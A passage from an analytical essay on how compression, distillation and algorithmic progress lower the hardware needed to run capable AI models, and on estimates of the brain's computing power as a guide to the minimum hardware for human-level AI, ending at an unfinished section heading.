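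The original experiments on the lottery ticket hypothesis used small image classifiers, and researchers later had to revise the hypothesis. *Pixelated Butterfly* (2021) summarises follow-up work in which the subnetworks reached full accuracy only if their training was stable against randomness, such as the order of the examples. Some methods can also find winning tickets without labelled training data. However, developers of large language models still train the full network. If the hypothesis holds for those models too, we can infer little from a compressed model's small size about the hardware needed to create it.

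### Training on a larger model's outputs

In ordinary training, a text supplies one right answer at each position. After "She poured the coffee into her", the next word might be "cup", and everything else counts as wrong. In distillation, a trained model (the teacher) supplies a probability for every token, say 60% for "cup", 30% for "mug" and 4% for "flask". The smaller model (the student) learns to reproduce all of these numbers by minimising

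loss = −Σ p_teacher(a) × log p_student(a)

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. A single sentence therefore carries more information than it would in ordinary training. Some versions first divide the scores behind the probabilities by a "temperature", which flattens them and gives unlikely tokens more influence.

A developer without access to the teacher's probabilities can still train the student on the teacher's written answers, as if they were ordinary text. DeepSeek trained smaller models on written answers from its large reasoning model R1. In a table compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scores 47% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and DeepSeek's R1-distilled model of the same size scores 62%. Part of the gain probably comes from reasoning at length, since Qwen's own reasoning model of that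 size, QwQ-32B, scores 59%.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The teacher's size affected the student only through how well the teacher predicted text. Better teachers produced better students up to a point, but beyond it they produced worse ones because the student could no longer match the teacher's predictions, an effect known as the capacity gap. Given enough data, ordinary training always caught up with distillation, so distillation gets a small model to its limit sooner but doesn't raise that limit. The study measured prediction of web text, and the result may not carry over exactly to skills such as long reasoning.

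### How much a parameter can store

A model must store an obscure fact, such as a museum's founding year, to give it without looking it up. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many such facts fit. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained models on short biographies of them. Because the facts were random, they could calculate exactly how much information the facts contained. A birth date, with 67,200 possible values, took 16 bits, and all the facts about one person took roughly 50. They then used each model's accuracy to calculate the fewest bits it could be storing. Once every fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, models of many sizes and shapes levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter.

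For a model with 8 billion parameters, that makes

8 billion × 2 bits = 16 billion bits = 2 GB of facts

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge (1.75 GB), so two gigabytes would be enough to hold all of it. But two gigabytes is a best case. When each fact appeared only 100 times in training, networks stored 1 bit per parameter, which would halve the total to 1 GB. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for such facts fell by a further factor of 20, though labelling the useful text with its source recovered most of the loss.

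Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and calculated

memorised bits = bits in the data − bits needed to write down the data with the model's help

A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a perfectly memorised sequence takes almost none. As the training data grew, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not add capacity.

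The two experiments use different tasks. Continuing a memorised sequence is simpler than recalling a person's employer from their name when the biographies word and order the same facts differently each time. Organising facts so that a question can retrieve them probably uses some capacity. In a third experiment, from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), models memorised random labels and stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The number of bits per parameter depends on the task, but in all three experiments capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

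Storage capacity also limits how far a model can be quantized without losing facts, since a file can't hold more information than its size. An 8-billion-parameter model with three-valued weights takes up 1.6 GB, so it can't hold 2 GB of facts. In practice, the loss begins before quantization reaches this limit. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits didn't reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits with GPTQ cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model would hold 0.7 GB.

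Real facts in released models follow a similar pattern. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models did not detectably outscore older ones of the same size, although they have improved fast on general benchmarks. According to Puri, the size needed for one fixed benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year. Better training seems to fit more skill into each parameter, but not more facts.

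### Which abilities go first

Pruned language models lose rare facts first. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned models with up to 33 billion parameters and measured how many weights they could remove before accuracy fell by a twentieth. The limit was 30% to 40% for trivia questions answered from memory, and 50% to 60% when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. When the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training, so that memory couldn't help, the limit was 70%. Models trained from scratch at different sizes showed the same difference between recalling facts and using information in the prompt.

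Quantization lowers scores on reasoning tests more than on general language tests. In Lian and colleagues' tests, quantizing the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 3 bits with AWQ cut its score on AIME, a high-school maths competition, from 77% to 20%, while its average on three general tests fell only from 64% to 60%. Quantized models also tend to write more before answering. When quantized to 3 bits with GPTQ, the same model used 49% more reasoning tokens. At 4 bits, it took slightly longer than the unquantized model to complete one benchmark, although it generated each token faster.

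Even 4-bit compression hurts performance on long inputs. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) found average losses of up to 23% when models had to retrieve information from texts of 128,000 tokens. The largest single loss was 59%, for Llama 3.1 70B in one format. Losses were up to five times as large in languages other than English.

Agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, combine long inputs with long reasoning, and they are also the closest to what a serious cyberattack requires. In DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, a typical task takes 150 tool calls and 50 minutes. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) compares quantized versions of Qwen3.8-27B on this benchmark. One existing 3-bit version stayed within a point of the original on AIME but completed only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks. A compressed model can therefore score almost as well as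 the original on a short test and still be much worse at long tasks.

Kim then showed that most of this loss was avoidable. Earlier methods used short pieces of web text to choose the rounding. Kim instead used recordings of the model working as an agent, counted errors only on tokens the model had written, and gave more bits to the parts of the network where rounding did the most harm.

| Version of Qwen3.8-27B | Size | AIME | DeepSWE tasks solved, of 113 |
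|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 54 GB | 97.7% | 44 |
| NariQ, 3 bits | 10.1 GB | 98.3% | 47 |
| NariQ, 2.5 bits | 8.4 GB | 96.5% | 46 |
| NariQ, 2 bits | 6.8 GB | 86.0% | 33 |

The small gains over the original are noise, since each version had one attempt per task, but the drop at 2 bits is real. The result covers one model and comes from the method's developer, and none of the benchmarks tests rare facts. Still, agentic ability now breaks down somewhere below 2.5 bits instead of somewhere above 3. Estimates of what cheap hardware can't do go out of date when the compression method improves, even if the model stays the same.

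Compression can also damage a model while barely changing its success rate. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave quantized models customer-service tasks. At 4 bits, Gemma 4 31B solved 65.4% of its telecom tasks, against 66.7% for the original, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per task, and with a limit of two, the gap in success rate widened to 17 percentage points. Only two of the ten combinations of model and task type showed significant damage of this kind, and models that rarely made the mistake at 16 bits rarely made it at 4. Each failed command by an intruder in a computer network may set off an alarm, so the number of errors could matter as much as the success rate.

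### What can stand in for size

Facts take up the most room in a model and are the first thing lost when it is compressed, so the obvious remedy is to store them elsewhere. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, or 27 GB at six bytes a word, which is a small part of a laptop's disk. The results of Jin and colleagues suggest that a compressed model can still use a passage well when given one. Similarly, a model that can run code doesn't have to do long calculations in its weights. But to use search well, a model must detect that it lacks a fact, choose a suitable query, and evaluate the results. Connecting two obscure facts is hard for a model that has stored neither and has no cue to look for them.

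A model can also make up for missing parameters with more computation. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes language models that run a few layers repeatedly, doing as much arithmetic as a 24-layer model with a fraction of its parameters. These looped models were worse than the full-sized model at answering questions from memory but better at simple reasoning exercises. Looping does not increase how much a model can store. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), models with and without loops both held about 2 bits per parameter.

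Writing out a long chain of reasoning is a more common way to use extra computation, but it takes time. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used an average of 18,600 tokens on each AIME problem. If every parameter took part in each token, an RTX 4090 could generate at most 67 tokens a second with a 4-bit model of that size. At that speed, one problem would take almost five minutes. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* found that a larger token allowance brought only small gains on basic maths.

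Mixture-of-experts designs like DeepSeek V4 Pro's save computation but not memory, because parameters that are idle for one token still store facts needed for others. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts that used 8.8% of their parameters at a time, and found that they stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than ordinary models with the same total number of parameters. Li likewise found that a model's total parameter count predicts its knowledge of rare facts better than the number active for each token. These designs therefore suit machines with plenty of memory but slow chips.

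### Someone has to train the larger model first

A developer can only quantize or prune a model whose parameters already exist, and distillation needs a working teacher. Busbridge and colleagues write the full cost of distillation as a sum of three parts. With the usual approximation of 2 FLOP per parameter per token, it is

6 × student parameters × student tokens (training the student)

\+ 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens (running the teacher)

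\+ 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens (training the teacher)

Suppose a 70-billion-parameter teacher is trained on 15 trillion tokens and then used to train an 8-billion-parameter student on 1 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 4.8e22 FLOP, running the teacher on the student's tokens takes 1.4e23, and training the teacher takes 6.3e24, which is 97% of the total. If somebody else has already trained the teacher, the compute needed falls by a factor of 34.

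Busbridge and colleagues found that training a single small model directly always gives a better result than training a teacher first and distilling from it with the same total compute. For a single model, distillation therefore saves compute only for people who can use a teacher that others have already trained.

A dangerous ability can spread by compression only after it appears in a model that someone trained at full cost, and that developer has some control over whether it spreads. Keeping the parameters secret stops outsiders from quantizing or pruning the model, but anyone who can ask it enough questions can still distill it by training a smaller model on its answers.

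## Estimates of the least hardware that general intelligence needs

Compression experiments start from an existing model, so they can't show how little hardware a better design would need. Most attempts to estimate that begin with the one generally capable system we know of, the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. A computer that does as much computation as the brain should be enough, given the right software, so the task is to estimate how much computation the brain does.

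### Counting the brain's operations

Brain cells, or neurons, send each other short electrical pulses called spikes across junctions called synapses. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts about how much computing power it would take to match the results, and summarised the answer in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). The method he trusts most is to count the spikes:

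1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second = 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses a second

The simplest models of a synapse need about 1 FLOP per spike. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case synapses are more complicated, which gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Computing when each neuron fires requires the same range, at 100 to 1 million FLOP/s for each of 1e11 neurons. He thinks learning probably fits within this range too, and that the brain's other signals, many of them slower or less precise, add little.

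Another method is to estimate the computation needed for a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scale up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work of detecting edges and motion takes 1e9 calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether you compare weight, neurons, synapses or energy use, so it would need 1e12 to 1e15. But the retina does more than detect edges, and neural networks that predict its actual output use roughly 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 1e16 and 1e20. The choice of retina model therefore changes the estimate by a factor of at least 10,000.

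Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which gives a rough upper limit on the compute needed to match the brain. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7e21 FLOP/s. The brain needn't work by anything like FLOP, so this limit isn't strict, but several experts were confident that the real requirement is far lower. Carlsmith also mentions, but didn't vet, estimates based on how fast the brain moves information, which range from 1e14 or less to 3e17.

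Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed. An RTX 4090 gaming card does 8.3e13 FLOP/s, so reaching 1e15 takes about 12 cards. His main range runs from a fraction of one card to about 1,200 cards.

### The case for a single gaming card

Steven Byrnes (2023), a safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, gave a lower estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He gave 75% odds that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI at human speed, and 85% odds that a top gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. By "human-level" he means able to do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He also assumes the method has been widely known for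 three years, so engineers have had time to make it efficient.

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count and reduces it. He thinks 1e15 synapses is too many, because not every neuron has the thousands of synapses that large cortical cells have, and he reads the evidence as favouring a firing rate of 0.1 spikes a second over 1. That leaves 1e13 to 1e14 spikes through synapses a second. He thinks one FLOP for each is enough, because on one plausible account the synapses and branches of a cortical neuron do little more than combine signals with AND and OR. His estimate is therefore at most 1e14 FLOP/s, about what the card can do.

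Byrnes considers even this estimate far too high, because engineers wouldn't need to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly much faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Byrnes guesses that implementing the brain's methods directly would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 100, though he says he has no justification for the number. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 video game console that ran at about 3 MHz. A programmer struggled to get a perfectly faithful software imitation of it to run on a 3 GHz PC, which has a clock speed a thousand times higher, while rougher imitations had played the same games on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s.

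Memory is harder to estimate, and Byrnes gets there by way of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters. He guesses that it would still work well if compressed to 100 GB, and that it would then hold 100 times as much as any person about grammar, celebrities, insects and so on. A person's knowledge of that kind should therefore fit in about 1 GB. It seems to occupy about a tenth of the cortex, so

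1 GB × 10 = 10 GB for the whole cortex

As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate 10 GB, and if anything, that rate seems too high to him. The card reads 1,000 GB a second, so it could read everything such a mind knows 100 times a second.

10 GB spread over 1e14 synapses is about 0.001 bits per synapse, compared with roughly 2 bits per parameter in language models. Byrnes's partial explanation is that synapses do calculations as well as store information, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. The clearest example is the visual cortex, where perhaps hundreds of thousands of small patches each have to learn to detect edges, while a convolutional network stores one edge filter and applies it across the whole image.

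In June 2024 Byrnes wrote that he was no longer comfortable with a limit below about 100 GB, up from his earlier 10 GB. A reader, Gunnar Zarncke, had pointed to Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. At a megabyte each, those books contain 9 GB of text. Byrnes thinks good compression might reduce this to 3 GB, but Peek also memorised telephone directories, which compress badly. Byrnes left his odds unchanged because he thought his other guesses allowed plenty of room for error.

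A card with 24 GB of memory can't hold 100 GB. That would take five cards. A single card would have to read the other 76 GB from a fast solid-state drive, which takes 11 seconds, while the original estimate had the whole of memory available every hundredth of a second. Byrnes could still be right about a single card if most knowledge is idle at any moment, because the card would then need to hold only the active part. People don't search everything they know for every thought, which is why a friend sometimes has to jog your memory. Peek's memory may also be the wrong standard, since Zarncke's impression was that Peek drew few connections between the things he had read. The single-card claim now depends on one of these points being right, which it didn't when the figure was 10 GB.

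### Why a brain-like circuit might need many cards

Byrnes takes his figure for arithmetic from the brain, which is huge and sparsely connected, and his figure for memory from a language model, which is compact. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the physics of brains and chips, argues that no design can combine such low arithmetic with so little memory. He gives the example of storing a three-dimensional scene. A neural network can store it in very little space, but the computer must then use every parameter to work out the colour of a single point. A large lookup table takes far more space but finds the colour in a few steps. On his view, the brain needs only 1e14 FLOP/s because it has so many synapses, and compressing its knowledge into 10 GB would require much more computation.

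Suppose, then, that engineers keep the brain's large circuit. In the comments on Byrnes's essay, Cannell estimates the cost of running it on graphics cards, which reach full speed only on dense blocks of numbers, where every input connects to every output. At most a tenth of the possible local connections in the cortex exist. The card would have to process the missing ones as zeros, at 100 updates a second:

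1e15 connections × 100 = 1e17 FLOP/s

That is 1,200 RTX 4090s. Even if software could skip the zeros, memory bandwidth would be a problem. A card running a single mind one thought at a time can't reuse the weights it loads, so each operation needs about one new byte from memory. At 1e14 operations a second, that is 1e14 bytes a second. One card can read 1e12 bytes a second, so Cannell concludes that it would take 100 cards.

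The hardware also needs enough memory to hold the circuit. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a synapse stores about 5 bits. At that rate, 1e14 synapses need about 62,000 GB, or 2,600 cards with 24 GB each. Cannell himself gives a round figure of 1,000 GPUs from 2021. He adds that those GPUs could do enough arithmetic to run 1,000 copies of the mind at once, because all the copies can share each weight as the chips read it. That averages one GPU per mind, but running even one mind would still take all 1,000. If Cannell is right, brain-like AI could be very cheap for the owner of a data centre but still out of reach for someone with a gaming PC.

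Byrnes replies that if the brain spent memory to save arithmetic, it would get more thinking out of each FLOP than a language model does, and he finds the opposite. He supposes that a tenth of the cortex does the sort of thing GPT-3 does, and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds:

10% × 1e14 FLOP/s × 0.3 seconds = 3e12 FLOP

He estimates that GPT-3 uses 3e11 FLOP for one forward and one backward pass, ten times less than the brain needs. This figure is too low. The usual 6 FLOP per parameter gives about 1e12, and Cannell, who counts slightly differently, gets 8e11. If the brain does only 1e13 FLOP/s, which he and Cannell both consider possible, it regains its advantage over GPT-3. The comparison also equates one human thought with one GPT-3 token, so it seems much too loose to settle which is more efficient.

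His other reply, that nobody has to copy the circuit neuron by neuron, is more convincing. Ten neighbouring synapses may act together as one connection, and where the brain represents something by a scattered group of active neurons, a program could use a serial number. The 1,200 cards would then be what an inefficient imitation needs. But nobody has written a more efficient version, so we don't know how much of the brain it could leave out.

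Another commenter, hold_my_fish, objected that Byrnes had assumed his conclusion, because measuring human knowledge against GPT-3 presupposes that GPT-3 already has room for everything human-level language ability requires. Byrnes replied by asking what the other hundreds of gigabytes would contain. He believes that decent models for recognising speech, producing speech, analysing images and controlling robots can each fit in less than 1 GB, but decent performance is some way below human performance.

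Spare memory capacity might be useful even if it holds very little information. In his 2024 corrections, Byrnes admitted that he had been careless about the difference between how much information a memory holds and how much it could hold. He now suggests that the brain tracks a vast number of unlikely guesses about the world, in case evidence builds up for one of them. The pseudonymous writer Gwern similarly proposes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that brains generalise well because they have far more adjustable connections than their data seem to require. A developer could remove the spare capacity after training, as the lottery ticket experiments did. But Byrnes expects a real human-level AI to keep learning while it works, so it would need to keep some. He guesses that this matters in fewer than 1% of the brain's operations. He also grants that memory bandwidth could be a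 serious constraint after all.

### Home computers, chess and insects

The lowest estimate comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction from AI. In the conversation transcribed in Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), Richard Ngo asked how much more existing hardware could do with better algorithms, and cited a measured 44-fold gain over seven years. Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He thought human researchers might eventually get the requirement down to a home computer from 1995, but he didn't know whether that would take a hundred years or a thousand, a caveat that people who repeat the claim tend to omit.

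Yudkowsky gave no calculation, but he explained why he doesn't base his estimate on the brain. He said that we know in detail how people and computers use energy, and that the two amounts are almost unrelated. He expects the same to be true of computation once we understand intelligence well enough to compare.

Byrnes finds two objections to the 286 claim plausible. The first is that seeing in real time takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame. Modest video of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second has 9.2 million pixels a second, and a typical 286 ran at around 10 million clock cycles a second. That rules out human-like vision but not general intelligence, since blind people do science. The second is that a 286 can address at most 16 MB of memory, less than a hundredth of the space needed for the facts in Wikipedia and English textbooks, and is too slow to make up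 for missing knowledge by working everything out afresh. The second argument seems better, though nobody has measured how much a mind has to know before it can work out the rest.

Old machines can run tiny versions of the modern type of network. Gwern's *'AI hardware' directory* lists a 2026 project that put a transformer with 25,000 parameters on a Commodore 64, also released in 1982. The transformer has a third as many parameters as the car's lane-keeping system.

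Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a better reason in 2018 to suspect that brains are inefficient at what we most want from AI. People once thought that chess drew on all of a player's intelligence, yet a program with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's can beat every human. In Byrnes's rough comparison, a superhuman chess network has perhaps 50 million parameters or fewer, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Evolution didn't select people for chess or science. Christiano thinks a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science, could conceivably outdo people at it.

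Chess programs also search through many positions for each move, so their parameter counts understate how much computation they use. And chess is a narrow task with fixed rules, like lane keeping. Christiano himself says that science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, and that nobody knows by how much.

At the other extreme, 108 forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave a median estimate in January 2023 of 3e17 FLOP/s for what a human-level AI would use five years after its first demonstration. That is 3,000 times Byrnes's figure and close to the speed of Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars. Metaculus also set a much lower bar than matching von Neumann. Byrnes suspects that the forecasters imagined a scaled-up language model that relies on brute force.

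### What would count as a lower bound

Carlsmith compares his project to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough to cross the river, but a better design might need only 5,000. Likewise, the brain shows, at best, that some amount of computation is enough, which puts an upper bound on the minimum hardware but no lower bound.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | RTX 4090s needed | What the number is |
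|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 1e14 | about 1 | Upper bound, given efficient software |
| Carlsmith, best guess | 1e15 | 12 | Amount more likely than not to be enough |
| Carlsmith, main range | 1e13 to 1e17 | 0.1 to 1,200 | Range for imitating the brain's signals |
| Cannell | 1e17 | 1,200 | Cost of running the brain's circuit as a dense network |
| Metaculus, January 2023 | 3e17 | 3,600 | Forecast of what developers will use |

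The number of cards is based only on their arithmetic speed at ordinary precision. An RTX 4090 is about 16 times faster in its low-precision mode, so a single card could in theory reach 1e15 FLOP/s, though this wouldn't help with memory.

Even the highest numbers in the table aren't lower bounds. If Cannell is right about the dense circuit, Byrnes hasn't shown that one card is enough, but showing that one card is *too little* would require ruling out every other algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Christiano suggested to Carlsmith a partial way to find a lower bound. He expected that for at least some tasks the brain's method is close to the most efficient possible and uses most of the brain. For those tasks, the brain's computing power would be a rough lower bound as well as an upper one, but Carlsmith didn't investigate the idea.

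The arguments against the 286 give real lower bounds, because they count pixels that must be processed or facts that must be stored whatever the algorithm. But they rule out little beyond machines from the early 1980s. Cannell's figure of 62,000 GB of memory is almost four million times 16 MB, and the arguments from the brain can't establish where between the two the minimum lies.

### An algorithm that nobody has

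Language models provide another kind of evidence because, unlike the brain, they are software that people can run. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that Kim compressed to 10.1 GB completed 47 of 113 long programming tasks, so that much ability needs at most one gaming card. The model uses only about 6% of the card's arithmetic capacity because reading the weights takes up most of the time. For this kind of work, Byrnes's 1e14 FLOP/s is therefore more than enough, and memory is the limit, as Cannell warned. But the model failed most of the tasks and is far less capable than von Neumann, and nobody has shown that the abilities of the largest models would fit in 10 GB.

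Byrnes wouldn't accept it as a test of his claim anyway, because he isn't talking about language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he predicts that they will never be able to found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year without human help, however much developers improve them. He expects a different algorithm that works more like the cortex to do that, and guesses that it will be discovered in 5 to 25 years. His evidence that it exists is that the cortex has roughly the same structure throughout, the instructions for building it fit in a small genome, and one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. He also says that nobody knows how the cortex works. It has about six layers, and dozens of theories disagree over what each does.

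His 75% is the chance that one card is enough, given that somebody has already invented a von Neumann-level AI and others have spent years refining it. His biggest reason for doubt is that researchers might miss some important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with scale. Actual systems might then need more hardware than the theoretical minimum, even if that minimum is low.

Byrnes argues that such a good algorithm could exist without anyone having found it yet, because simple ideas can take a long time to find. Suitcases could have had wheels many years before they did, and researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data until Judea Pearl and others found an elegant framework. He also doubts that language models will discover the new algorithm by themselves, and expects them to remain tools for human researchers.

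A commenter on the same essay argues that early versions would run on large clusters first because they would be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain. The commenter expects somebody to automate big parts of AI research on a cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. This seems likely, since developers already own the clusters and have no reason to wait for an efficient version.

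### Whether training could be cheap too

A person takes about 20 years to become a competent engineer, so Byrnes reckons that "training" an engineer costs about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work. For language models, he cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that the same ratio might be several hundred million. If brain-like AI had the human ratio, training it would take

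1e14 FLOP/s × 20 years ≈ 6e22 FLOP

which is about 24 years of work for one RTX 4090, compared with more than 1,000 years for a 30-billion-parameter language model.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes gives an even lower estimate. He expects training from scratch to need 1,000 times less computation than GPT-4, which took about 2e25 FLOP, and thinks it might take many months on a single consumer card. An RTX 4090 would need almost eight years to perform 2e22 FLOP at ordinary precision, or six months if it could use its low-precision mode at full speed throughout. But he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which are still cheap and hard to track, and to finish in a couple of weeks.

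Byrnes says he has no great explanation for why brains have such a low ratio. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that a network as large as the brain would ideally learn for millions of years, but that people die long before that. If so, the human ratio is low because life is short, and copying it would mean stopping training early. Byrnes thinks this is at most part of the explanation. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) points to how people learn. They can look for exactly the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, while a language model mostly reads text that others wrote. The essay predicts that AI training will become more like human learning and need fewer examples as a result.

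The human ratio also leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before childhood. Byrnes thinks the brain's design is simple enough for a small team to find by trial and error. But each full trial is another training run, and 1,000 runs at 2e22 FLOP each would take as much computation as training GPT-4. Only people who copied the finished design would need just one run.

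## How quickly frontier performance reaches consumer hardware

Nobody has found the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects, but ordinary language models are already getting smaller for a given level of performance. Evaluators publish the scores of most notable models, so researchers can measure how long it takes for a model that runs on a gaming PC to match what was once the world's best score. Epoch AI did this in August 2025 and found a lag of 6 to 12 months.

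### One gaming card against the frontier

Epoch AI first calculated how large a model each card can hold. It assumed 4-bit weights, at an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter, plus a cache for 8,000 tokens of text and some memory for the software. For a model with 27 billion parameters, that comes to

14.6 GB (weights) + 7.1 GB (cache) + 2.1 GB (software) = 23.8 GB

which just fits the RTX 4090's 24 GB. The limit for the RTX 5090, with 32 GB, is about 40 billion parameters. Epoch AI then took the highest-scoring models over time, both among those small enough for a card and among all models. It fitted a straight line to each group's scores and measured how many months apart the two lines were.

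The average lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning. It was 6.3 months on an index by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis that includes both tests. The lag was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers.

In July 2025, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, nearly matching the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored 222 days earlier, in December 2024. The two were also close on MMLU-Pro (82% and 84%) and on Artificial Analysis's index (51 and 52). EXAONE takes up about 17 GB at 4 bits, so it fits on an RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500 at the time. But frontier models had improved by then, and xAI's Grok 4 had just scored 87% on GPQA Diamond.

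Some of this progress came from the card itself. The RTX 4090 doesn't have enough memory for EXAONE under Epoch AI's assumptions. Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning Plus had the best GPQA Diamond score by then among the models that fit on the 4090, at 69%.

The allowance for the cache was also rather small. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which Epoch AI estimates would require a cache of about 16 GB. The RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25 billion parameters, which is not enough for EXAONE. Newer designs with much smaller caches, such as Gemma 4, have reduced this problem.

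### Fewer parameters for the same score

Puri fixed the score instead of the hardware and measured how the model size needed to reach it changed. The data came from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It listed the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six tests of reasoning, maths, knowledge and following instructions. For each date, Puri took the models that beat a given average score and recorded the size that a quarter of them were smaller than. For an average of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. It also fell at the four other score levels, which ranged from 30% to 50%, and the trend was similar on each individual test.

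The paper is from January 2026, but the leaderboard closed in February 2025, so the year in question probably ended around then. A score of 35% wasn't especially high even then, when the best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%. The method also depends on which models people upload. If hundreds of hobbyists upload fine-tuned versions of the same small model, the 25th percentile falls even when the smallest model that can reach the score is no smaller than before.

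Xiao and colleagues reached a similar figure with a different calculation, which they call the densing law. They define a model's density as

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

where the effective parameters are the number that a reference series of models would need to get the same score. A 3-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. They found that the highest density among open models doubled about every three and a half months, which makes roughly 11 times a year. This isn't fully independent support for Puri's result, because both studies rely on the benchmark scores of open models from overlapping periods.

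One reason for the trend is that developers train small models on far more text than they used to. Training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models have grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. The extra training costs developers more, but it improves a model of a given size, so users need less hardware for the same performance.

### The falling price of a fixed score

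Small models often make up for their size by writing longer answers, which parameter counts don't capture. The price of running a whole benchmark does, because it covers every token the model writes. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined token counts with the lowest available prices from April 2024 to October 2025, and fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

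The logit, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a further point is harder to gain or lose. The term of interest, β₂, gives the rate at which the price of a given score changes. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on GPQA Diamond and on a set of competition maths problems. Across all models, it fell about half as fast. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, there were just 21 prices from 19 models, and the data are consistent with no decline.

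Companies charge these prices for access to models in data centres, so the prices also reflect competition and cheaper chips. To isolate the effect of better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which any company can offer, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was a factor of about 3 a year. This is the most relevant number for someone who keeps the same gaming card, and it's much lower than Puri's tenfold fall in size. Longer answers probably explain part of the difference.

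The fall was also very uneven. The price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. According to Mozilla figures in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, the price of output comparable to that of GPT-4, an older standard, fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, or about 3.7-fold a year.

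### Phones, laptops and gaming cards in 2026

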